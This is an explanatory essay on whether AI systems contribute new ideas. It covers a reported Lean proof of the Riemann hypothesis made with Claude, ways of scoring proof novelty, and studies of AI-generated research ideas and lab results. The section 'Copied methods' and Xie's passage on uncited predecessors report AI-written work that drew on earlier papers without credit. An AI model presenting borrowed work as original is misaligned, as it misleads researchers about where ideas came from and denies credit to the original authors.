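In that setting, arithmetic wraps round at a prime *p*, as hours wrap round at 12. When *p* is 5, for example, the equation *y*² = *x*³ − *x* has seven solutions. In general it has about *p* solutions, and the analogue of Riemann's hypothesis for this equation is that the number of solutions differs from *p* by at most 2√*p*.

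Stepanov counted solutions by building a polynomial that is zero at every one of them. A polynomial of degree 12 has at most 12 zeros. But if it has a triple zero at each solution, as (*x* − 2)³ has at 2, there can be at most four solutions. Raising the multiplicity *m* of the zeros sharpens the bound. The remaining error is roughly *p*/*m*, and Stepanov could raise *m* to about √*p*, so the error falls to about √*p*.

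Mathematicians detect a repeated zero by differentiating the polynomial, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Carrying Stepanov's argument over to ordinary primes therefore requires a substitute for multiplicity. Alpöge and Claude use a chain of theta lifts, which are established operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. Each lift imitates a further unit of multiplicity.

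For a sum over primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of length √*X*, or about 1,000 lifts for primes up to a million. This length seems natural from Stepanov's arithmetic, because an error of *X*/*m* falls to √*X* when *m* is √*X*. Here is a much simplified version of the analogy.

| Stepanov's setting | Ordinary primes |
|---|---|
| Solutions of an equation | Primes and their powers up to *X* |
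| Repeated zeros at every solution | High divisibility by primes |
| The degree limits the number of zeros | A number's size limits its divisors |
| Multiplicity of about √*p* | About √*X* theta lifts |

The tension between divisibility and size is one of the proof's central ideas, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. Pafnuty Chebyshev used a far simpler form of it in the 1850s. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 things from 20. Every prime between 10 and 20 divides this number, so the product of those primes, 11 × 13 × 17 × 19 = 46,189, can't exceed it. The number's size therefore limits how many primes there can be between 10 and 20.

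In the new proof, the construction gives an upper bound on how far a weighted sum over primes can rise above its expected value. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the code, identifies this estimate as the difficult part. The rest uses well-understood methods. A zero with real part 0.6, for example, would make the sum swing up and down by about *x*^0.6, but the bound is close to *x*^0.5, which rules out upward swings that large. The same argument rules out any zero with real part above 1/2. Zeros come in pairs mirrored across the line at 1/2, so none has a real part below 1/2 either.

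### What Alpöge and Claude each did

The work took about six weeks and, according to thezvi's timeline, began with another AI result. OpenAI's October release contained an argument that Alpöge recognised as Stepanov's method without multiplicity. He then saw how to combine two quite different ideas in a simplified setting and steered Claude to the corresponding situation for the primes. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" from there.

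Accounts differ slightly on how much of the decisive idea came from Claude. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, says Alpöge credits Claude with using a chain of theta lifts. In the passage thezvi quotes, Alpöge wrote that the toy setting "led us" to examine such chains, and credited Claude specifically with the chain's length. He also mentioned tens of similar surprises.

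In a news report reprinted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge and Claude to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. It seemed clear to him that Alpöge had played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore.

This nearly reverses the division of labour that Tao described in March, in which models provide breadth and experts provide depth. Alpöge noticed the link between distant subjects, the spark that Holyoak thought machines lacked. Claude then took the argument deep into a specialised area outside Alpöge's expertise. The Hindustan Times reports that he admitted his summary of those parts "might make zero sense".

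But the evidence for this division is thin, consisting mostly of one participant's account and a timeline that Claude compiled afterwards. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which went public the day before the announcement.

### Reading 17 million lines

Alpöge released the proof as Lean code, so others could check it before anyone could explain it. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed that the formal statement and the proof were correct. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* records a separate check in which all 175,187 files compiled and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

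The 250,000-page written version, which news reports took seriously, was a joke, as Alpöge said three days after the announcement, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* and Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis*. But the 17 million lines of code are real, and a proof of that size still depends on saved intermediate results.

But most of that length didn't reflect depth. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the earlier length.

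Explanations for human readers have advanced more slowly. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, wrote a 265-page guide with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses, but proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but also leaves the main arithmetic bound unproved. Both accounts are clearest about the steps that use familiar methods. Any new technique is more likely to be in the estimate they leave to the Lean code.

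Keating's first impression was that the proof used "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann proof. But the new proof's ingredients include theta lifts, Galois representations and Iwasawa theory, which are all established tools. James Maynard, also at Oxford, thought it was too early to say how much of the proof was conceptual theory-building and how much was existing technique.

In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to measure the proof's breadth by sorting the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. Two were AI proofs and three were human ones, including Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Riemann proof ranged over the most fields, effectively 12, and had the highest share of links between steps in different fields, at 29 percent. These figures are rough because software assigned whole files to fields based on the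 names in them, but they match mathematicians' impressions of the proof's unusual range.

Tao raised two possibilities in March, new mathematics or a new connection between areas, and the evidence so far favours the connection. In October, five weeks before the announcement, he still thought the problem needed something beyond current AI and might remain unsolved until about 2050. Of the four levels, the proof reaches at least that of a new combination. Its use of an ever longer chain of theta lifts in place of multiplicity may well be a new technique.

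One sign of a real technique is that it works on other problems. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to the zeta functions of two large classes of number systems. According to Root.cz, the formal proof compiles but takes three outside results as axioms, and someone still has to confirm that these axioms match the published theorems.

People may also have been close to their own proof. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, a draft of more than 900 pages by Alessandro Masullo became public. Masullo had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI, using a completely different approach. His former adviser, Brian Conrad of Stanford, called the draft credible and without major gaps, though Masullo says it isn't ready for submission. If Masullo's proof holds up, the problem didn't require an AI system's breadth, even if the solution Alpöge announced used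 it.

### Does a proof nobody can explain show depth?

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the Lean code, described the situation in November as knowing that the proof is correct without knowing what it is. For many mathematicians, understanding the proof is what matters most. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, Radziwiłł, whose own work contributed to the quasi-Riemann proof, said that mathematicians ask why something is true and that "this doesn't answer it at all". Conrad thought it was outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it.

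The objection is older than this proof. In September, more than two dozen Fields Medal winners signed an open letter, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes the letter as a warning that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. The signatories accepted that AI can solve major problems but saw solutions as a proxy for understanding.

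*The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) explains why. People can't make good use of an answer they don't understand, and often can't even tell which question they should have asked. Cohn therefore considers an impenetrable solution "barely progress at all". Cohn's example is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, which has had little impact because other mathematicians haven't been able to follow it. The comparison is only partly fair to the Riemann proof, because Mochizuki's proof has no Lean certificate.

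De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, separate two meanings of "proof". A logical proof is one that a machine can check, and an intelligible proof is one whose ideas mathematicians can grasp and reuse. They were writing about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, but the Riemann proof is a clearer example of a logical proof that is not intelligible, because it arrived without a conventional paper.

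These are good arguments about the purpose of mathematics, but they have much less bearing on what the solver can do. Depth means solving hard problems, so a correct proof of a statement that experts had failed to prove for 167 years is evidence of depth, whether or not anyone can explain the proof. Some of that depth belongs to Alpöge, who chose the approach. Cohn allows that a messy AI solution may contain "genuinely novel and important ideas".

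Zador suggests a less flattering comparison, with the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 largely by searching through more moves. But Deep Blue could score an unfinished game to guide its search, and Lean can't score an unfinished proof. Success therefore depended mostly on judgement, whether Claude's or Alpöge's, about which of the countless possible arguments to pursue.

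Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, used a similar analogy to defend Alpöge. In the Hindustan Times report, he imagines a library of every possible book, in which Alpöge found the one containing the proof but didn't claim to have written it in the traditional sense. Finding the right book there is as hard as writing it, because almost every book is nonsense. Calegari accepts that proof and understanding are now different things, but expects the proof to lead to understanding: "Now the work on RH can begin."

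The quasi-Riemann proof gives this reply some support, because experts had worked through it within two weeks. But it came with a 199-page paper and a readable companion, which the Riemann proof lacked. Shorter code helps, but it still isn't ordinary mathematical language. Two attempts to write out the whole argument in such language run to 1,155 and 1,687 pages, according to Root.cz. AI systems wrote much of both, and no independent person has fully reviewed either.

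Cohn also points out that mathematicians get less credit for polishing a discovery than for making it, even when they understand it better than its discoverer. Mathematicians have hundreds of AI proofs left to read, so they may be slow to explain any but the most famous.

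## How the novelty of a proof can be measured

Experts have read only a few AI proofs closely, mostly the famous ones. Several researchers have looked for ways to judge the novelty of hundreds of proofs, either by having an AI model read them or by calculating a score from their Lean code.

### Grading the tools in OpenAI's release

In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie examined 38 of the 372 families of results that OpenAI released in October, choosing them because their problems were prominent. Xie was looking for new mathematical tools in the proofs, such as a lemma, a construction or a way of organising an argument. For each family, Claude Fable 5.1 read the proof, picked out up to three candidate tools, compared them with earlier work and graded them.

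| Grade | Meaning | Families |
|---|---|---|
| New | No precedent found, though the parts may be classical | 16 |
| New combination | Known ingredients, apparently joined or applied in this way for the first time | 9 |
| Incremental | A refinement of a known technique | 1 |
| Unclear | Too little evidence to decide | 0 |
| Mixed | Partly new and partly a combination, or on the border | 12 |

Xie gives no totals because so many of the verdicts are mixed. The counts above come from sorting the 38 verdicts and treating labels like "new strategy" as new.

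One of the top grades went to a proof about colouring the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Seven colours are enough. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey showed that four are not, by finding a network of 1,581 points that needs five. OpenAI's model proved that five aren't enough either, using arguments about areas and averages rather than a bigger network. These arguments don't apply directly to every colouring, because some are so irregular that their regions have no well-defined area. The model therefore showed that if any colouring with a given number of colours exists, there is also a colouring, in a slightly weaker sense, whose regions do have areas. Claude found no earlier theorem of this kind.

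The only result graded incremental shows that a fluid can carry out any computation if one stirs it with a suitable force. This sounds more radical than its grade, but one can choose a smooth flow first and then calculate the force that would produce it, and the model built its flow from decades-old methods for simulating computers.

Many of the other tools were old theorems applied outside their usual fields. One proof showed that, on average, knowing whether a number has an even or odd count of prime factors reveals almost nothing about the next number. It relied on Mark Braverman's 2009 theorem that simple circuits can't distinguish truly random bits from bits that only look random in small groups. The model expressed its questions about remainders as simple circuits, so it could treat the remainders as if they were independent. Claude found no earlier use of Braverman's theorem in number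 theory and graded the proof as a combination bordering on new.

If specialists confirmed even a few of the 16 top grades, the "no new techniques" view would be hard to defend. For now the grades are weak evidence, because an AI model made all the first judgements. Xie later reviewed the mathematics with help from GPT-6 and corrected the descriptions of the theorems, but didn't repeat every literature search. For some families, Claude hadn't done a fresh search. The top two grades also overlap, since a new way of organising classical parts could reasonably get either. For example, a proof about the speed of matrix multiplication counts as new, although it follows a template from a 2026 paper by Alman and Li that OpenAI's manuscript doesn't cite.

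Xie lists an uncited predecessor for ten of the 38 families. In one case, the published summary of the model's reasoning cites a 2025 paper six times, but the finished manuscript does not mention it.

Reuse is better evidence that a tool is worth having. Xie took a lemma from a proof about three-layer circuits and used it to prove a similar result for any fixed number of layers, three or more. But Xie found no new foundational theory, conjecture or category of object in the 38 families. The "no new concepts" view predicts this, although proofs written to settle an existing conjecture are unlikely to contain a new conjecture.

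### Surprise in bits

Formal proofs allow a more mechanical measure, because Lean records every earlier result that a proof uses. *PriorProof* (Somani, 2026) calculates how surprising it is to use those results, given the mathematics available when the proof was written.

The surprisal of an event with probability *p* is −log₂ *p* bits. An event with probability 1/2, like heads on a coin toss, has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1000 has about 10 bits. If two events are independent, their surprisals add up, so both together have about 11 bits.

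PriorProof starts from the statement of a theorem and ignores its proof. It finds the 32 most similar earlier theorems in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, which hundreds of people have written. From the proofs of those theorems, and from broader counts across the library, it estimates the probability *q* of each kind of ingredient. It then looks at the ingredients the proof really used and calculates

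*S* = Σ *wᵢ* × (−log *qᵢ*),

where the weight *wᵢ* is smaller for ingredients that are common everywhere. Somani uses natural logarithms, which changes the unit but not the ranking. Only results from before the quarter in which the theorem entered Mathlib count as earlier, so a method that later became standard can still be surprising in its first proof.

To test the score, Somani showed mathematicians 76 different pairs of topology proofs from 2024 and asked which proof in each pair took the less standard route. Twelve of the pairs were chosen by hand as clear contrasts. PriorProof agreed with the majority of three raters on 53 of the 76 pairs, or 70 percent, while guessing would have matched about 38. It agreed on 11 of the 12 clear contrasts and 42 of the other 64. Somani excluded a fourth rater's answers, mainly because that rater typically spent about seven seconds on each pair.

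The raters were unanimous on only 49 pairs, so no score could have agreed with all of them on every pair. GPT-5 mini, a small language model, matched the majority on 60 pairs when asked the same question, seven more than PriorProof. That difference could be due to chance, but PriorProof showed no advantage in accuracy. Its advantage is that a user can trace a high score to the ingredients that caused it.

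An unusual proof is not necessarily deep, however. Fermat's Last Theorem gives a very short proof that the cube root of 2 is irrational. If the root were a fraction *a*/*b*, then *a*³ would equal *b*³ + *b*³, which the theorem rules out. Almost nobody proves irrationality this way, so the proof's surprisal would be very high, but it offers no insight that the easy textbook argument lacks. Somani acknowledges that a long detour or an irrelevant exotic result can raise a proof's score, and for this reason warns against using the score as a reward in training.

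Deep proofs can also get low scores. PriorProof doesn't count new definitions, so it would miss the kind of novelty that Galois's groups had. It also doesn't count new connections between ingredients that are each common in proofs of that type of theorem. The unit distance proof would probably score highly, because results about distances between points rarely use algebraic number theory. The proof that a non-sofic group exists might not, because the two papers it combined were already about that question.

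Somani hasn't yet scored any AI proofs, but proposes to compare human and AI proofs of the same theorem next.

### Two thirds of the zeros

In *Proof Perplexity*, Das and Banerjee (2026) applied a related measure to an AI proof, Claude's work on the zeros of the zeta function. The proof, which Alpöge and a co-author posted in August, shows that more than two thirds of the zeros have real part 1/2. Das and Banerjee did not test the later November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all of the zeros have this real part.

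Das and Banerjee split the proof into 2,399 steps. For each step, they tested whether an automated prover could rebuild it from Mathlib and the previous steps in at most 50 moves, and whether its structure, including the results it used, was typical of some area of Mathlib. They converted each answer into a number between 1/501 and 1, then took the surprisal of the lower number. The proof's perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal, with larger steps counting for more.

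The result was 388 out of a possible 501, so the average step was about as surprising as a random choice among 388 equally likely options. Of the 2,399 steps, 1,992 were at the maximum of the scale. Taken literally, these figures would mean that nearly the whole proof is original.

Two of the steps show why that reading is wrong. Anthropic's technical report singles out one inequality, about the rank and trace of a matrix, as the proof's new ingredient, but its surprisal was 3.0. Another step, von Neumann's trace inequality, had the maximum surprisal, 6.2, although it dates from 1937. Nobody had added it to Mathlib, so the prover couldn't find it. The second question alone would have been enough to identify it as ordinary linear algebra, but keeping the lower number discarded that information.

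The size weights are also unreliable. A table gives the size of one step as about 64.7 million, but the text gives the largest size in the proof as 68,703. Das and Banerjee recommend reading the result as a sign of what can't be recovered from Mathlib, not as a count of new ideas.

### Absence from a library is not novelty

Searching more than Mathlib might solve this problem. In *Beyond Correctness*, Porto (2026) built an automatic novelty checker that translates a paper's theorems into Lean and tests whether standard commands can prove them immediately. It then searches Mathlib. If it finds nothing there, it searches two indexes with a total of about 17 million theorem statements from papers and textbooks. A language model decides whether any match from the indexes is equivalent to the new theorem.

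Porto tested the idea on papers that their authors had withdrawn because the results were already known. Twelve of the withdrawal notices named the earlier work. Neither index contained any of these twelve earlier works, even when Porto searched for them by name, so better matching could not have helped. Most were published before 1991, including a result that Hardy and Littlewood had proved around 1928. The problem may be worst where a checker is most needed, since people are most likely to rediscover a result by accident when the original is hard to find.

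Translation into Lean also causes errors. Porto checked seven translations that Lean had accepted and found that only four expressed the original theorem correctly. During development, a model once defined "congruent number", a term from number theory, as "True", and Lean accepted the definition.

Translating proofs into Lean can also hide a real difference between them. Euclid and Leonhard Euler proved in very different ways that there are infinitely many primes, but Porto's system translated both proofs into a reference to the same Mathlib theorem. A measure based on Lean code therefore compares formal versions of proofs, which may differ more or less than the ideas behind them.

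### Proofs that repeat themselves

*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compares how people and AI systems build proofs, but doesn't try to score the novelty of any particular proof. Aryal compiled a random sample of 96 of the 524 Lean projects in OpenAI's library. The study compared about 26,000 AI proofs with 143,000 from Mathlib and measured, among other things, how well the proofs avoid repetition.

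If a proof needs the same ten-line argument five times, writing it out each time takes 50 lines. Proving it once as a lemma and referring to it five times takes about 15, which saves 35. OpenAI's proofs achieve 31 percent of the savings available to them, which in this example would leave about 39 lines. Mathlib's achieve 73 percent, which would leave about 24. Part of the difference comes from commands that make Lean search for a proof automatically, but a gap remains among proofs that use none of these commands, with 55 percent for OpenAI's and 86 percent for Mathlib's.

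Many intermediate claims in OpenAI's proofs also aren't useful. Forty percent of the proofs would be smaller without their intermediate claims, compared with 13 percent of Mathlib's.

Noticing a recurring argument and naming it is a small-scale version of introducing a mathematical concept. Aryal's results therefore suggest that AI systems often solve a problem without organising what they found. The results don't show that the ideas are old, because a new idea is still new even if a proof repeats it five times. Someone can also organise the ideas later, as Sernau and colleagues did when they shortened the Riemann proof.

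Mathlib is also a demanding standard, since other contributors review its proofs before accepting them. In Aryal's comparison of the text of proofs, a simple language model trained on Mathlib had an average surprisal of 5.15 bits per token on Mathlib code it hadn't seen, 6.67 on Lean code that people had written for particular research projects, and 7.00 on OpenAI's code. So more than four fifths of the apparent gap between human and AI code also appeared between Mathlib and other human code. Names accounted for most of the difference between Mathlib and OpenAI's code, so it was weak evidence of a difference in mathematical content.

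### Euclid from the ground up

Ordinary written proofs have a measurable structure too, because they cite earlier results. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, using only the definitions, axioms and propositions available at each point. They compared the models' citations with those in Thomas Heath's English edition.

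One measure of the overlap between two proofs is the number of results both cite, divided by the number at least one cites. If Heath's proof cites five results, a model's cites six and they share three, the overlap is 3/8, or about 0.38. The average overlap was about 0.37 between the AI proofs and Heath's, and about 0.68 between proofs from different runs of the same model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The models relied more on first principles than Heath did. About 40 percent of Opus's citations were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13 percent of Heath's. Proposition 18 of Book V is an extreme case. In modern notation, the proposition is that if *a*/*b* = *c*/*d*, then (*a* + *b*)/*b* = (*c* + *d*)/*d*. Euclid argues by contradiction from three earlier theorems, while Opus worked directly from the definition of proportion, so the two proofs had no citations in common. Telling GPT-6 Astra to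 prefer established propositions barely changed its overlap with Heath.

The *Elements* is so widely available that all three models had almost certainly seen it in training. They evidently didn't just reproduce it, but their proofs were more similar to Euclid's than an overlap of 0.37 suggests. An AI judge, whose work two experts partly checked, found that Opus took a different route in only about 27 percent of cases. In most of the others, it followed Euclid's argument but cited things he had left unsaid. Even where the routes differed, Euclid's own proof indirectly depended on about half of the extra results Opus cited.

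The study also has only one human version of each proof. Two runs of the same model are more like one author writing a proof twice than like two different authors. If proofs by two human geometers working independently also overlapped by about 0.37, the models' choices would not be distinctively artificial.

### What a sample of human papers would add

Xie's grades need a human comparison even more. Claude gave 16 of the 38 families its top grade, for new tools, but nobody knows how many human papers would get the same grade. Tao estimates that existing methods cover about 80 percent of the work in leading papers, which suggests that many would count as combinations. If Claude gave the same share of human papers its top grade, either OpenAI's proofs are about as inventive as human ones or Claude's grades don't capture the difference. Specialists could find out which by regrading some papers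 from each group.

The human papers would have to address equally prominent problems, and Claude would have to grade them without knowing who wrote them. They would also have to be as recent as OpenAI's, because Claude may have learned an older paper's methods in training, and its literature search would find later papers that use them. A tool that was new in 1995 would therefore look familiar to Claude.

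Thirty-eight papers in each group would be too few to detect anything but a large difference. If the true rate were 42 percent for both groups, chance alone could easily make the observed rates differ by up to 22 percentage points. With all 372 families and as many human papers, that margin would shrink to about 7 points.

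## Whether new ideas hold up where no proof checker exists

Lean can check an AI proof at almost no cost. In most sciences, a new idea is a guess until somebody runs an experiment, which may take months and still leave room for doubt. An idea can therefore look original and promising long before anyone finds out whether it works. The most careful comparison of AI and human ideas comes from research on language models, where experiments are fairly cheap.

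### The same ideas before and after the work

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto paid 49 researchers to write one idea each for a new way of prompting language models. Each idea had to address one of seven topics, such as reducing bias or making answers more factual. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed duplicates, expanded the rest into proposals and ranked them. A model rewrote all the human and AI proposals in the same style, and 79 experts scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing which ones people had written.

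The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could be due to chance. The human ideas may not have been the researchers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers ranked their idea in about the top 43 percent of their past ideas.

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas, 24 from the AI system and 19 from people. They could change experimental details but not the proposed method. Each researcher spent an average of 103 hours and wrote a short paper, which new reviewers scored blind on the same scale.

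| Average score, 1 to 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell by 1.0 to 2.0 points on every measure, while scores for the human ideas fell only on the overall measure. The AI ideas ended up with lower scores than the human ideas on every measure. With only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance, but the larger drop for the AI ideas is statistically significant.

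Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that the method would work, but reviewers of the finished projects could see that some methods barely beat a simple prompt, used too much computing or had been compared only with weak alternatives. The AI system had also planned experiments that were too expensive. Researchers replaced a proposed human evaluation with an automatic one in six AI projects and no human projects. Leaving out those six did not change the result.

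Part of the drop may be a statistical effect. The AI ideas that researchers carried out had scored about half a point higher for expected effectiveness than the average AI idea in the first study, while the human ideas they carried out had scored about a quarter of a point lower than the average human idea. Unusually high or low scores tend to move towards the average on a second judging. This could explain up to about 0.8 points of the 1.8-point difference between the AI and human drops in effectiveness, but very little of the difference between their drops in novelty.

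The AI ideas' full-point drop in novelty is also odd, because carrying out an idea doesn't make it less original. Either the new reviewers knew of more similar work, or disappointing results lowered their opinion of everything else. In both cases, the earlier novelty scores were a poor measure of originality.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far behind current models, and nobody seems to have repeated the whole experiment with a 2026 model. One obstacle is the hundred hours of expert work per idea. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a system that avoids this by turning hundreds of model-generated ideas into code, running them in parallel and using the results to guide the next round. It works on two problems in training language models, where a computer can run the entire experiment.

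Other studies compare AI ideas with what human researchers went on to do. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026), AI systems generated ideas from a set of papers. Their ideas covered 28.5 percent of the keywords at the frontier of each field a year later, while human papers that cited the same starting papers covered 36.5 percent. In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026), automated researchers scored only 0.15 on average for how closely their ideas matched those in human papers, and 0.29 when only the best idea per paper counted. But human researchers help decide what the next year's frontier is, and a brilliant idea that nobody else had would score badly on both tests. The results therefore show that AI ideas differ from human ones, but not whether they are better or worse.

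### Copied methods

Some AI-written research ideas that looked new drew heavily on earlier work without credit. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to assume that AI-written research documents contained copied work and to look for the sources. The 50 documents included 36 new proposals from Si and colleagues' system and 14 that earlier projects had published as showcases. The experts found that 12 of the 50 (24 percent) had copied a method or borrowed heavily from earlier papers without credit, and the earlier papers' authors agreed. The figure rises to 36 percent when cases in which those authors could not be reached are included.

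One of the showcased AI proposals, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", matched a 2023 paper step by step. Both proposed measuring how sure a model is by comparing several of its answers. The paper recorded the similarities in a "weighted adjacency matrix", which the AI proposal called a "resonance graph". Si and colleagues' reviewers had not noticed the match, probably because they were asked to rate the idea, not to find its source.

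The system's filter for copied ideas removed only about 1 percent of proposals. Gupta and Pruthi tested similar filters on papers that GPT-4o had disguised. As with Porto's rediscovered theorems, finding the earlier work was harder than recognising it. A model recognised about 89 percent of the copies when it saw the original next to the disguised version, but caught between 51 and 69 percent when it had to find the original through a search engine.

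The study's definition of copying includes some recombination. Seven of the 12 confirmed cases matched one or two earlier papers throughout, but the other five mixed methods from two or three papers. Mathematicians have praised AI proofs for similar recombination. Failing to credit the sources is a fault in either field, but an uncredited combination can still be new. The study also had no human proposals for comparison, and experts who expect plagiarism may overestimate it. In four cases, the earlier papers' authors lowered the experts' similarity score by two points or more.

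### Novelty against usefulness

The ideas that lost value in practice may have done so because of a general trade-off between novelty and usefulness. *Combinatorial Creativity* studied this trade-off in small models that looked for paths through an artificial network of concepts. A path counted as more novel if it was longer and used rarer kinds of link. It was useful only if it joined the right two concepts, included certain links and avoided others. As the number of such rules grew, the models more often failed by breaking a rule than by producing a familiar path. Larger models did better overall, but the trade-off remained.

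More novel ideas are likely to hold up somewhat less often, whoever proposes them, because they depend on more steps of reasoning and errors compound across those steps.

*Combinatorial Creativity* goes too far in taking the persistence of the trade-off as a reason to doubt the long-term creative potential of current language models. The models it tested had at most about 100 million parameters and had to produce a path from memory. A system that can check a path and try again could discard the ones that break a rule. The trade-off would then require extra attempts, which are much easier to make in a network of concepts than in a hospital.

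### Hypothesis, test and revision

Song, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, tested what happens when models can revise their ideas. In eight projects from biology, chemistry, materials science and physics, a model proposed hypotheses, a computer program tested them, and the most promising ones went into the next round. The researchers also wrote 1,125 questions about tasks that come up in such research.

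In one project, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched 1.37 million candidate molecules, each with a metal atom at its centre, for the one whose electrons shift most in an electric field. Each model found it within 100 suggestions. A random search of 100 suggestions would succeed about once in 13,700 attempts. The models did poorly on questions about the properties of such molecules, so they apparently didn't need detailed knowledge as long as they could see which suggestions did better.

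The result was the opposite for planning how to make a molecule from available ingredients, where the models knew the parts well but lacked depth. GPT-5 correctly answered 85 percent of the separate questions on this, but the models' full plans often contained impossible molecules or reactions and were no better than those from older specialised software. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason in writing, did best of the language models.

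Song and colleagues found that reasoning abilities tuned for mathematics and code brought negligible gains in many of the projects. This is some of the most direct evidence against easy transfer from mathematics. However, the study tested models from late 2025, which solved far fewer research problems in mathematics than those of late 2026. Every project also used a simulation or another program to evaluate results, so even the successes came under conditions closer to mathematics than to a laboratory, where cells can die unexpectedly.

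### Ideas that worked in a laboratory

Some AI proposals have passed physical tests. In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 for pairs of cheap, approved drugs that might kill breast cancer cells but spare healthy ones. GPT-4 proposed 12 pairs, made up of drugs already used to treat other conditions, such as high cholesterol and parasitic infections. The researchers found none of the pairs in the cancer literature, although earlier studies had tested several of the drugs separately on the same type of cancer cell.

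Five of the 12 pairs had a larger effect on average than the better of their two drugs alone. Three of those five scored above the established cancer treatments used as controls. After seeing the results, GPT-4 proposed four new pairs, and three had positive scores. Most of these combined drugs that had already looked promising in the first round, so GPT-4 used the evidence sensibly.

The effects were modest and were measured in cells in a dish. The experiment didn't include randomly chosen pairs of similar drugs, so nobody can tell how much better GPT-4's choices were than chance. A proposal can also pass a test even when the reasoning behind it is wrong, and some of GPT-4's reasons were wrong for this setting. It suggested one drug because it reduces stomach acid, but there is no stomach acid in a dish of breast cells. That pair failed. Another pair scored slightly above zero, although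 GPT-4's reason for choosing it was about how the kidneys handle sodium.

Protein design has produced stronger results in 2026. A binder is a small protein that attaches to a chosen target, and many drugs work this way. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, Claude designed binders for 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Two outside companies made and tested the proteins. Between 22 and 35 percent of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15 percent in the field. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports a 40 percent success rate for the target RBX1, compared with 3.7 percent for human entrants in an earlier competition.

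Roughly two thirds to three quarters of the designs failed, but this matters little when a laboratory can test many at once. If each design has a 25 percent chance of working, ten independent designs give a 94 percent chance of at least one success. The proteins were new, and some bound several times more tightly than any published before. Scientists had pursued the same goal of designing binders for years, and one of Claude's targets, TNFα, is already the target of the drug Humira. On the four levels of novelty, the designs are at least solutions to new problems, and nothing reported about them requires placing them higher.

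In another 2026 result, an AI system studied brewer's yeast in a robot laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology, as Wik (2026) describes in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*. A logic program, rather than a language model, searched about 60,000 recorded facts for patterns, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*. Combined with chemical measurements, these patterns gave 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids. A language model then helped design the experiments. The researchers tested hypotheses about five of the amino acids and found, among other things, that the substance aminoadipate partly protects yeast from formic acid. Yeast is among the most studied organisms in biology, so the work filled a small gap in a large literature.

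In *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (2026), Bassi reports that researchers used about 950 AI agents to search a huge DNA database and found an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. The sequences were already in the database, but no one had noticed the system. Its function is still unknown, and a single find doesn't show how often such searches succeed. The announcement also started an argument about credit. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* describes critics who think that presenting AI as the discoverer misrepresents science, in which knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing collection of tools.

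### Choosing among thousands of ideas

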